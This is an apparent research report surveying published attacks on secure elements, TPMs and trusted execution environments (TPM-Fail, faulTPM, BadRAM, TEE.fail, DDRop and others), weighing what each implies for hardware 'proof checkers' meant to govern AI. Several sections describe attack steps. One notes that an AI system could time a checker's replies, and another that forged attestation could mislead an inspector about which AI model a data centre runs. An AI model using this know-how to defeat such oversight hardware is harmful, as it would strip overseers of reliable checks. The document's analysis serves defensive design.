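Repeating a check forces the attacker to land another fault in the same run. If each fault succeeds independently with probability *p*, getting past *k* checks takes 1/*pᵏ* attempts on average. With *p* = 1%, that means 100 attempts for one check, 10,000 for two and a million for three. At 30 attempts a second, these take about 3 seconds, 6 minutes and 9 hours. If the proof checker accepted only one request a minute, and the attacker could not disable that limit, getting past two checks would take about a week and three almost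 two years.

The faults are not always independent, as Hextree's reliable pair shows. Secure elements are also vulnerable to multiple faults. Hériveaux first read a secret from one Microchip secure element with a single laser fault. Its successor made two security tests during the same command, and *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) describes how he defeated it with two laser faults.

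Redundant encoding protects stored values, as repetition protects checks. If a single bit records a yes-or-no answer, one flip reverses it, so designers store several copies or use long patterns that a random error is unlikely to produce. This makes direct corruption much harder, but it did not stop Cullen, who replaced a whole value with another, or Ledger Donjon, which attacked the override.

Random delays are meant to make the attacker guess when the check will happen. The RP2350 can wait between 0 and 127 clock cycles before some instructions, so a pulse at a fixed time should usually miss. But an attacker who can see the delay in the chip's power use can wait for it to end before sending the pulse. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) now advises customers not to use the delays, because they can make attacks easier to time.

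Lockstep processors run the same program on two cores and stop if the results differ. An attacker has to cause the same error in both cores or disturb the circuit that compares them. A voltage dip might affect both cores in the same way, so designers often run one a few cycles behind the other. Lockstep roughly doubles the processor's size, and it does not help if both cores receive the same corrupted input.

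Designers can also search for weak points before manufacturing a chip. CEA-List's *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks* reports that the French institute and Graz University of Technology were the first to demonstrate that a processor and its start-up code are robust to fault injection. Such an analysis depends on assumptions about what each fault can do and how many faults the attacker can inject, so its result, like a proof of masking, holds only if its assumptions do.

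### Attacks that failed

Espressif's ESP32 V3, a cheap wireless chip, shows both the value and limits of repetition. After attacks on an earlier version, Espressif made the start-up code read important settings several times. Delvaux and colleagues report that Ledger's laboratory tried to corrupt these readings with a series of electromagnetic pulses and found it infeasible, probably because of the repetition. The laboratory still recovered the chip's encryption key by other means, including measuring its power use.

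Delvaux and colleagues then found an attack that needed only one pulse. They altered the encrypted software so that a checksum, which the chip calculates before it verifies the signature, equalled an address they had chosen. The pulse made the processor jump to that address and skip the signature check, despite the repeated readings. About 2% of attempts worked, so at 3.4 attempts a second, the average wait was roughly 15 seconds.

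Ambre Iooss tried to make Qualcomm's Snapdragon 845, a processor for phones and robots, run unsigned code, but failed. *Fault injection attacks on the Snapdragon 845*, published by it4sec, describes how she analysed the chip, simulated faults and tried them on real hardware. Researchers probably publish far fewer failures than successes, so the public record makes chips look somewhat weaker than they are. But one researcher's failure is weak evidence that a chip would withstand a team that can keep trying for years.

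Requiring signatures from two proof checkers would only double the number of attempts an attacker needs, because the attacker can work on the first device until it signs and then move on to the second. At a 1% success rate, that takes about 200 attempts. Skipping two checks inside one device takes about 10,000, because both have to be skipped in the same run. Buying the two devices from different makers would help more, because the attacker would need to develop a second attack, and Muench and Gaasedelen each needed months or years to develop one. The designers could also make both devices sign within the same short session, so that a failed attempt on either would send the attacker back to the start.

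## How have Trusted Platform Modules been broken?

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is probably the closest thing in ordinary use to a proof checker. It holds keys and uses them only when a set condition is met, usually that the computer has started the right software. Windows 11 requires a TPM, so researchers have had good reason to attack these chips and many machines to test.

### What a TPM does

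A TPM depends on the computer's start-up software to report what is running. Before each program starts the next one, it calculates a hash of that program, known as a measurement, and sends it to the TPM. The TPM keeps a running summary of the measurements in a platform configuration register (PCR). No command can simply overwrite this register. Instead, the TPM joins each new measurement *m* to the old value and stores the hash *H* of the two together:

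*PCR*(new) = *H*(*PCR*(old) ‖ *m*)

A register that starts at 0 and takes in measurements *a*, *b* and *c* therefore ends at *H*(*H*(*H*(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*). If malware has replaced the second program, the register ends at a different value. The malware cannot correct this, because its measurement went in before it started running. Only a reset of the TPM returns the register to 0.

The TPM can seal a secret to these registers, which means encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only when the registers hold specified values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals its key this way. The laptop can then start without a password, but the disk stays locked if someone moves it to another machine or changes the start-up software. Decryption can also require a PIN. Windows normally sets the TPM to lock after 32 wrong guesses and then allow one more every ten minutes, so even a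 short PIN is useful.

A TPM can also sign a report of its registers with an attestation key, which lets a remote server check what software the computer started. This check is reliable only if the key is inside a genuine TPM. A certificate authority confirms that it is by using a permanent endorsement key that the manufacturer installs at the factory.

Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, with physical protection like a smart card's. Others, called firmware TPMs, are programs that run on a security processor inside the main chip. They have no exposed connection to the main processor, but they have no permanent memory of their own, so they store their keys and counters encrypted on an ordinary flash chip nearby.

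### On the wire

When a laptop with a separate TPM starts normally, the TPM unseals the disk key and sends it across the motherboard to the processor. Nurmi, of the security company WithSecure, points out that this connection is unencrypted by default. A thief can switch on a stolen laptop and record the key as it passes. The chip's defences against needles and lasers don't prevent this, because the TPM is supposed to release the key at this point.

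The equipment is cheap because the connection is slow, generally running at around 25 megahertz according to SCRT's *TPM sniffing* (2021). Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes extracting the key with a circuit board that cost about NZ$40. Microsoft maintained that an attacker would need skill and lengthy access, so a researcher known as stacksmashing timed himself. Fabio's *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (2024) reports that he got the key in that time with less than $10 of hardware, though he had built his device beforehand. NVISO's *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) demonstrates the attack on a Dell laptop that NVISO chose as typical of corporate machines.

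The current TPM standard lets the processor and the TPM agree on a temporary key and encrypt the secrets they exchange. This stops an attacker who only listens, but not one who sends commands to the TPM. In 2004 Bernhard Kauer discovered that he could reset an early TPM without restarting the computer. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) showed that this reset still worked on a laptop and a desktop running Windows 11, both with Infineon TPMs.

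The attackers started each computer with their own copy of Linux, which left the wrong values in the TPM's registers. They then reset only the TPM, which cleared the registers, and sent it the measurements that a normal Windows start would have produced. The registers then held the expected values, so the TPM released the disk key. The attack took less than ten minutes per computer and needed only jumper cables costing at most $5. Encrypting the connection to the TPM would not have helped, because the attackers' own software was at the other end.

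A PIN stops both attacks when the attacker is a thief, because the TPM will not release the key without it. It would not stop the owner of a proof checker, who would know the PIN. Listening is less of a threat to a proof checker, since its signed approvals do not have to be secret. The reset attack is a greater threat because a TPM's registers record whatever measurements someone sends, and it might be just as easy to send false inputs to a proof checker that received its rule or its data over a similar wire.

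### In the arithmetic

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) measured how long TPMs took to produce signatures. They tested Intel's firmware TPM in five computers and separate chips from three makers. An Intel TPM took about 130 milliseconds to produce an ECDSA signature, and they could time this very precisely with the computer's main processor, which ticks billions of times a second.

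The signing time depended on the nonce, the fresh secret number in each signature. Intel's program processed the nonce four bits at a time and skipped any leading groups of zeros. One nonce in 16 starts with four zeros, and signatures with those nonces finished slightly sooner. The researchers needed about 78 of these faster signatures, which gave 78 × 4 = 312 known bits, more than the 256 bits of the key. They could expect to find that many among 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures. A lattice-reduction program, the same kind of tool NinjaLab later used on Google's Titan key, then recovered the signing key.

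The STMicroelectronics chip leaked in a similar way, but its program skipped zeros one bit at a time. The researchers collected about 40,000 signatures and used the fastest 35.

| Target | Attacker's position | Signatures | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator of the computer | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Ordinary user of the computer | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
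| Intel firmware TPM | Another computer on the network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics chip | Administrator of the computer | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

The network attack targeted a virtual private network (VPN) server that used its TPM to prove its identity to each visitor. Without touching the machine, the attacker connected repeatedly, timed the replies and recovered a key that would let him impersonate the server. The two computers were on the same local network, so the timings were less noisy than they would be across the internet. An AI system that sends requests to a proof checker can also time the replies, so the checker's designers would have to make every signature take the same time.

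Such leaks are avoidable, since the ECDSA signing time of a third chip, made by Nuvoton, showed no dependence on the nonce. But certification had not prevented the leak in the STMicroelectronics chip, which had a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL4+ under a protection profile that explicitly covered timing attacks. Intel's firmware contained an outdated version of the company's own cryptographic library. Both companies produced fixes in 2019.

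### In the host processor

A firmware TPM can be no more secure than the processor that runs it. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) attacked AMD's firmware TPM through the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor that starts before the main cores. The Secure Processor loads its software from the flash chip, along with the public key for checking the software's signature. It checks that the key is AMD's by comparing the key's hash with a value built into the silicon.

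The researchers put their own public key on the flash chip and used a brief voltage dip to make the comparison succeed anyway. The processor then accepted software they had signed. That software extracted a secret from which the processor derives the keys for the TPM's stored state. With those keys, the researchers could decrypt the state and read whatever the TPM stored or had sealed, regardless of any conditions on its use.

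The equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for test probes. With practice, the researchers needed two to three hours with each new computer. The extracted secret never changes, so a second attack on the same computer took about 15 minutes and required no voltage dip.

After this attack, the protection a PIN gave depended on how the disk-encryption software used it. BitLocker also uses the PIN to encrypt the disk key, so an attacker who has extracted the TPM's secrets still has to guess the PIN. A graphics processor can make about 1,000 guesses a second, enough to try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in ten seconds, but guessing a long passphrase can take years. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll relied on the TPM to check the PIN and did not use the PIN for encryption, so the attacker could get the disk key immediately.

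A proof checker's rule is like the PIN in the Linux tool, because an attacker who steals the signing key can sign without satisfying the rule. Designers cannot easily copy BitLocker's solution, because a proof is public and the owner can produce a valid one for a harmless request.

### Forged certificates

In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws, found by researchers at Intel, in the example code it publishes for TPM manufacturers. Either flaw could let an attacker obtain a certificate stating that a key was safely inside a TPM when the attacker had a copy of it.

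One flaw was a simple programming mistake. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that the code did not clear a memory slot properly before reusing it, so a TPM could vouch for a key that was not inside it. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes the other flaw, another timing leak, this time in RSA decryption. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a challenge that only the genuine TPM should be able to decrypt. An attacker who timed many decryptions could work out the answer to a challenge for a key of his own.

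The timing attack reveals roughly one bit per decryption, so a certificate authority can defend against it with a deadline. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a TPM that takes 100 milliseconds per decryption. A deadline of 100 seconds would limit the attacker to 1,000 decryptions, too few to recover even half of a 2,048-bit message. Authorities can also detect false certificates made possible by the memory mistake by changing how they check a TPM's answers, even if the TPM has no update.

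Both attacks require privileged access to the TPM, which a machine's owner normally has. They also show that a valid signature may not prove that a device is genuine, even if the attacker has not stolen the device's key. The synthesiser in the earlier example would be safe because its designers gave it one fixed public key. A system with thousands of proof checkers would probably rely on certificates and would be exposed.

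### Turning back the guess counter

An attacker who cannot read a firmware TPM's encrypted state can still copy it from the flash chip and restore the copy later. The copy contains the earlier count of wrong PINs, so an attacker who restores it after every few guesses never reaches the limit.

Many recent computers guard against this with a counter in the flash chip that should only go up. If the count in the saved state does not match the counter, the processor rejects the state as out of date. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) examined nine computers and found two ways around the counter. Both used an interposer, a small board between the flash chip and the motherboard, built around a microcontroller that costs about $5.

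AMD's processor sends the flash chip a command to increase the counter but does not read the counter afterwards to check that it increased. The interposer blocked the command and returned a false confirmation. Intel's processor does read the counter, and the flash chip authenticates its response with a secret key. But the researchers extracted that key from flash chips made by Winbond, a leading maker, by briefly lowering the chips' voltage. Intel's processor set up the same key at every start, so the researchers had to extract it only once.

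On an HP laptop with an AMD processor, the team made about four guesses a minute at the PIN for Windows Hello, the Windows login system. Trying every four-digit PIN at that rate would take 40 hours, compared with 69 days at one guess every ten minutes. On a Framework laptop with an Intel processor, they made 34 guesses a minute at a BitLocker PIN, which cuts the time to try every six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days. The actual speedup was larger, because both laptops normally allowed only one guess every two hours after reaching the limit on wrong guesses.

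Two AMD desktops had no flash counter, so the team only had to write an old copy back to the flash chip. Three Intel machines also lacked the flash counter but detected the same attempt, apparently because Intel's processor has its own counter.

Proof-checking hardware might need a reliable record of its past operations even if it had no PIN. With hash-based signatures, for example, it would have to record which of its single-use private keys it had already used. An owner who could restore an old state could make it sign several harmless requests with the same key, and a few such signatures can reveal enough to forge another. The record of used keys would therefore have to be inside the protected chip.

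### What remains in shipped machines

| Weakness | Machines still exposed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the disk key on the wire, or resetting the TPM | Many with a separate TPM and no start-up PIN | Set a PIN |
| TPM-Fail | Any that missed the 2019 fixes | Update the firmware or replace the chip |
| faulTPM | AMD processors of the Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations | No complete fix; a long passphrase still protects a BitLocker disk |
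| Forged certificates | AMD and Intel firmware TPMs without the 2026 updates, and possibly others | Update the firmware; change how authorities check TPMs |
| Restoring an old state | Probably most AMD machines, and Intel machines that use Winbond's counter | New firmware from AMD; new chips from Winbond; longer PINs |

The extent of the certificate problem is uncertain. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists 37 organisations, and in mid-August the status of 31 of them, including Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics, was still unknown. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* gives dates from May to August 2026 for the fixes AMD sent to computer makers. Each maker then has to prepare an update for its own models, which the Trusted Computing Group warns is slow. The group also advises certificate authorities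 to assume that someone may reinstall the old firmware, unless they know that every TPM prevents it.

No company had committed to fixing the causes of the counter attacks when Werling and colleagues published in November 2026. Winbond was considering a new version of its chip. Microsoft had agreed to raise its recommended minimum for Windows Hello PINs to six digits, which would lengthen the 40-hour attack to 168 days. AMD has since issued a security bulletin about its part of the problem, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年* (2026). Ferreira expects AMD machines to need new start-up firmware (*AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, 2026).

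### Around the armour

Most of these attackers went through a TPM's connections, its code or the processor that ran it, so they never had to get past the TPM's physical protection. Tarnovsky's attack with needles is the main exception. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) may be a smaller one. It records a side channel that can reveal one type of TPM key to someone with physical access, and rates its severity as low.

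This pattern is weak evidence that the chip's physical protection is strong, because few people would spend months opening a chip when $10 of equipment gets them the disk key. If designers blocked the cheap attacks, a state could still pay to open the chip.

The pattern is relevant to where a proof checker should go. Researchers in the same Berlin group have given different advice about TPMs. In 2023 Jacob and colleagues preferred separate chips for keys that should never leave the device, because they knew of no attack that had extracted a separate TPM's entire state. Tarnovsky's attack arguably had. Two years later, *Not Discrete Enough* argued that TPMs inside the processor were superior because they have no exposed connection to attack.

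Both arguments have merit because they concern different failures. A separate tamper-resistant chip makes the key harder to copy, while putting the checker inside the main processor makes its input harder to alter. A proof checker needs both protections, so its designers would have to put the key, the rule, the checker's working memory and any counters inside one tamper-resistant chip. That chip would have to be much larger than a TPM, which was not designed for long calculations.

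## How have Intel's and AMD's protected execution environments been broken?

A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX, runs inside a full-size processor, so it can handle calculations far too long for a TPM. But the processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, which anyone who opens the server can reach. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used this access to steal keys or forge attestations on all the main server designs, using equipment that cost about $10 to $1,000.

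### How the processor keeps its owner out

SGX protects part of an application, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are newer and protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to prevent this.

The processor encrypts data only when sending it out to the memory modules. Data inside the processor is unencrypted, so the processor controls which programs can reach it. Under SEV-SNP, for example, it checks a table of who owns each page (a small block) of memory before allowing access. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that all SGX enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so only the access checks keep them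 apart. TDX and SEV-SNP give each virtual machine its own key.

Attestation works much as it does with a TPM, but the signed report contains a measurement of the software in one virtual machine, and Intel or AMD certifies the key that signs the report. A remote customer checks the report before sending any secrets. The designers of a proof checker could likewise give the checker's signing key only to a virtual machine whose measurement matched the real checker's.

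Google's review of TDX notes that the design does not guarantee availability, because a hypervisor can simply refuse to run a virtual machine.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory protection can offer three properties. Confidentiality means someone who reads the memory learns nothing about its contents. Integrity means the processor detects data that someone has altered. Freshness means the processor also detects when someone has put back old data that it once wrote itself. A message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that depends on a secret key, provides integrity but not freshness, because an attacker can restore an old value together with its old MAC.

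The original SGX, for laptops and desktops, had all three. It gave each 64-byte line of memory a version number that changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the encryption formula for schemes of this kind:

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(address ‖ version)

The same value therefore looked different each time the processor wrote it. To stop an attacker from restoring an old version number, it protected these numbers with a tree of counters whose top stayed on the chip.

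The tree made large memories slow. *SecDDR* (2022) reports that early SGX protected only about 96 megabytes. Johnson and colleagues write that each further level of the tree would multiply the protected memory by eight. Four more levels would cover 384 gigabytes, so a terabyte would need five. The processor might then have to fetch a counter from every level each time it read a line of data.

Intel removed the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. The replacement, a standard encryption method called AES-XTS, uses the address and a key but no version number. It is therefore deterministic, meaning the same value at the same address always has the same ciphertext. Old ciphertext also decrypts correctly. TDX and SEV-SNP have the same weaknesses.

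This is what each design offers against an attacker who can reach the memory modules:

| Design | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Partial | No | No |
| TDX | Partial | Optional MAC | No |
| SEV-SNP | Partial | No | No |

Intel disclosed the change. In their comparison of the two versions of SGX, Johnson and colleagues state that the server version has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. They add in a footnote that its encryption is suitable only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not one who watches it change.

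### Attacks from 2018 to 2024

In 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues disclosed Foreshadow, which broke SGX with software alone. To save time, a processor may run later instructions before an access check has finished, then cancel the results if the check fails. Foreshadow made the processor do this with unencrypted enclave data in its innermost cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The cancelled instructions left traces in the cache, which the attackers detected by timing memory accesses and used to extract SGX's attestation keys. Intel responded with updates that clear this cache when an enclave stops running.

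Plundervolt, which Kit Murdock and colleagues disclosed in 2019, also needed no extra hardware. Intel processors let privileged software adjust their supply voltage, and the attackers lowered it just enough to cause errors inside an enclave. They could then recover the private key from a faulty RSA signature, using a method Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton had described in 1997. Intel let computer makers disable the voltage control, but another team got around this by connecting wires to the processor's voltage regulator and sending it commands directly, as Buhren and Krachenfels recount in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021).

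Buhren and Krachenfels attacked the AMD Secure Processor, which manages the encryption keys for AMD's protected virtual machines. They used a voltage dip to make it accept their public key as AMD's. The same method later broke AMD's firmware TPM. The equipment cost about $42. They prepared one server in under four hours, and the attack took between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes on average, depending on the processor. It gave them the secret from which the chip's attestation key is calculated. AMD had tied this key to the firmware version so that an update would replace a stolen key. But the chip derives the secret for each version by hashing the secret for the next higher one. The researchers gave their own program the highest possible version number, 255, and could then calculate the keys for every version.

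The BadRAM attack of 2024 targeted the memory module. Each module has a small chip that reports the module's size when the computer starts. The attackers changed this chip to report more memory than the module had, so that two addresses referred to the same memory location. They could then use the second address, called an alias, to reach memory that the processor was guarding under the first. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) reports that the attack cost about $10, required access to the module only once and broke SEV-SNP's attestation. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reports that AMD rated it only medium severity. AMD added a check for aliases at start-up, which Intel's server designs already had.

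### Battering RAM

Johnson and colleagues had written that no hardware could detect one kind of alias while the server was running, so Intel relied on trusted firmware to look for it during start-up. That check does not help if the memory changes its behaviour later.

Battering RAM exploited this gap. Researchers from KU Leuven and British and German universities disclosed the attack in autumn 2025. They built an interposer that sat between a memory module and its socket and behaved normally until the checks were over. Then, "with just a flip of a switch", as they told The Hacker News (2025), it redirected protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled. KU Leuven says the board costs less than €50.

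The attacker needed brief access to the server and control of its software. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the attack could read and write anything in SGX enclave memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. The attack did more damage to SGX because SGX enclaves share a key, so an attacker's own enclave could decrypt data that the interposer had redirected to it. The attack worked only with DDR4 memory, and newer servers use DDR5.

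### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed at about the same time that an attacker could steal keys by observing memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a passive interposer, built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, that recorded the encrypted traffic to DDR4 memory. The attack extracted an SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes, according to Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

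The team announced a version for DDR5 that October. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues write that a hobbyist could build the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They recorded its signals with outdated logic analysers, which capture digital signals on many wires at once. They had to slow the memory down so that the analysers could keep up.

The attack exploits deterministic encryption. To create an ECDSA signature, a program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret nonce. Many programs save time by first calculating a table of small multiples of that point. They then split the nonce into groups of a few bits and use each group to choose an entry from the table. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit nonce requires 64 choices.

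The attackers could not decrypt the entries, so they built a dictionary of the ciphertexts and matched each encrypted value on the wires to an entry in it. Each match gave them another few bits of the nonce. They recovered the whole nonce, and therefore the private key, from a single signature.

They also needed control of the operating system. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to enable TDX or SGX, and the interposer could capture only part of the traffic to one of them. So the team changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that module, force it out of the processor's caches and pause the enclave at the right moments. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a three-minute attack that also requires a compromised operating system.

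The main target was a small Intel enclave that certifies attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. The team took its key from a server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a customer checking for missing updates would have found none. With the key, they could certify their own attestation keys and use any computer to sign any report they liked.

The team also attacked AMD's newest server processors, which have a feature called ciphertext hiding that stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature does not hide the traffic on the wires, and the team extracted signing keys from a virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key, but that does not stop an attacker who recognises the data itself.

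Several blockchain services had relied on TEEs so that users would not have to trust the server operators. On Secret, a network for private contracts, the team took a key directly from one server's enclave and used it to get the master key that all the network's validators shared.

### How a stolen Intel key undermined Nvidia's protection

Most AI computation runs on graphics processors, and some of Nvidia's have a protected mode for confidential computing. The graphics processor can sign a report that it is genuine and in this mode. But the customer's program starts in a virtual machine on the main processor, which passes data to the graphics processor. The customer therefore has to trust both chips and know that their reports came from the same computer.

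Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to forge the main processor's report, then presented a real Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. This worked with a programming notebook host and a language model interface, both built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. The researchers did not have to steal an Nvidia key or open a graphics processor.

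The same trick could defeat an inspector who used attestation to check which AI model a data centre was running. The operator could pass on a report from a properly protected graphics processor while doing the real work on another. Tegmark and Omohundro propose graphics processors that would run only code that came with a proof. These would avoid this problem if each one checked the proof itself.

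### DDRop

The next attack, in September 2026, also changed what the processor read. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that stops writes to DDR5 memory from taking effect. It corrupts a command so that the memory module discards it, and blocks the module's error signal. The processor therefore doesn't detect that the write failed, and when it reads the address again it gets the old value, which still decrypts correctly.

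The board runs at full DDR5 speed, so the attacker does not have to slow the memory, which someone might notice. An attacker can install the board in minutes and do the rest through software, but needs control of the hypervisor. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read data.

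The attack on TDX targets the page tables, which translate the addresses that a virtual machine uses into real locations in memory. Intel's trusted firmware manages these tables and encrypts them with the virtual machine's own key. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker starts a virtual machine and leaves carefully chosen data in one page of its memory.
2. The hypervisor asks the firmware to turn that page into a new page table.
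3. The firmware writes empty entries over the old data, but the interposer drops the writes.
4. The processor reads the attacker's data as if it were a valid page table.

The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any location in memory. The researchers report that this worked every time.

They used this access against another customer's virtual machine by corrupting the settings that control debugging. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching debugging on. Once it was on, the hypervisor could copy the machine's memory unencrypted. The researchers then restored the original settings, so the customer saw no sign of the attack. The attack worked only in TDX's default mode. The optional mode adds a MAC to each line of memory and would detect data encrypted with a different key.

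The attackers forged an attestation even with the optional mode enabled. They started a rogue virtual machine, which could contain any software, and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a trusted machine. The MAC did not prevent this because the measurement was encrypted with the rogue machine's own key. When the rogue machine requested a report, Intel's firmware signed the false measurement.

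A proof checker that received its signing key after attestation would be open to this attack. The owner could start a virtual machine that approved everything, give it the real checker's measurement, and wait for the designers to send the signing key. The owner would not need to steal an attestation key first.

Dropped writes might also make a genuine checker give the wrong answer. Suppose the checker stores its verdict in memory and has just accepted a harmless request. If it then rejects a dangerous request but the interposer drops the write recording the rejection, the checker would read back the old verdict, "accepted". The attacker would have to force the new verdict out of the processor's cache and drop the write at the right moment. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not test this, but the hypervisor gives an attacker considerable control over a virtual machine's timing.

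### From $170,000 to $159

Chuang and colleagues trace the usual $170,000 estimate for memory-bus equipment to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019). The attack in that paper, Membuster, observed only the memory addresses a program used, which the processor did not encrypt.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Membuster, 2019 | About $170,000 | Pattern of memory addresses |
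| BadRAM, 2024 | About $10 | Forged SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | Control of SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap, 2025 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Keys from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| DDRop, 2026 | $159 in parts | Control of TDX memory; forged TDX attestation |

The thousandfold fall in cost compares different equipment. DDRop's board drops writes but cannot record traffic, so it does not replace an expensive analyser. The $159 figure assumes a batch of ten and excludes research and assembly. Chuang and colleagues argue that the earlier figure was always far too high, since second-hand instruments were good enough. Secret, one of the networks they broke, had cited the expense of such attacks as a reason not to worry about them. The cost of the first published attack is therefore a poor guide to what a later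 attacker must spend, especially since the DDRop team has published its board designs and code.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Both companies regard these attacks as outside their threat model, the list of attackers that a product is meant to stop. AMD says it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) or Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*). SecurityWeek reports that Intel took a similar position on Battering RAM, urged customers to protect their servers physically and pointed to an encryption feature on some of its processors. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

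AMD has at least once released mitigations for an attack while maintaining that it was out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack, which requires physical access, and the company released the mitigations in December 2025.

The researchers answer that confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the cloud provider, which has physical access to every server. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a technician could install an interposer, a supplier could hide one in a delivery, and a government could compel access. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes the security veteran HD Moore, who was surprised that the companies would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

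The companies' technical documents support their position. Intel plainly stated in its 2021 paper what server SGX did not protect against. But the companies' general descriptions were less careful. When AMD introduced the first version of SEV in 2016, it said that even a malicious data-centre administrator would be unable to access a customer's data. The dispute matters little for a proof checker, because its owner may be the attacker. If a chip's makers exclude the owner's physical access from their threat model, the chip is unsuitable for checking proofs, at least without further protection.

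Some services now try to confirm that a server is in a trusted data centre, or accept reports only from specific processors known to be in secure places. Location is hard to confirm. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine elsewhere. Neither confirming the location nor restricting the processors would help if the opponent owned the data centre.

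### Attacks without an interposer

Researchers have also continued to break SEV-SNP through software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in November 2026. Both need control of the hypervisor, and Mior also needs control of the server's start-up software.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that stops AMD's security processor from fully setting up the table that records who owns each page of memory. The attackers redirected the processor's writes to a graphics card they controlled, which apparently returned the expected values when the processor checked them. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table was never filled in. The attackers could then forge attestation reports. They could also read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, which worked in all 1,000 attempts. They tested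 one current processor and think two older generations may also be vulnerable.

Skyfall recovers data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache when the hypervisor makes it fail to start. The researchers extracted a disk-encryption key from a test machine, which they had modified to pause while the key was exposed.

Memory encryption does not prevent either attack, but AMD can fix both with updates. It had released its own firmware and microcode by August and planned to give server makers the remaining fixes in November and December. Another AMD notice, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, describes a server setting that could make the security processor read old data from memory. An attacker therefore does not always need an interposer to exploit the lack of freshness protection.

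Updates only help if customers can tell which servers have them. SEV-SNP includes the firmware version in its attestation, so a customer can refuse an outdated server. But a server owner who has extracted the chip's underlying secret, as Buhren and Krachenfels did on older processors, can also forge the reported version.

### What freshness would cost

Bringing back version numbers would address both weaknesses of current memory encryption. Encrypting the same value twice would no longer produce the same ciphertext, and a tree of counters would let the processor detect when old data has been replayed.

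Storing an 8-byte version number and an 8-byte MAC for each 64-byte line would add 25% to the memory required. The rest of the integrity tree would add about 2% more, so protecting a terabyte of data would take about 270 gigabytes of extra memory.

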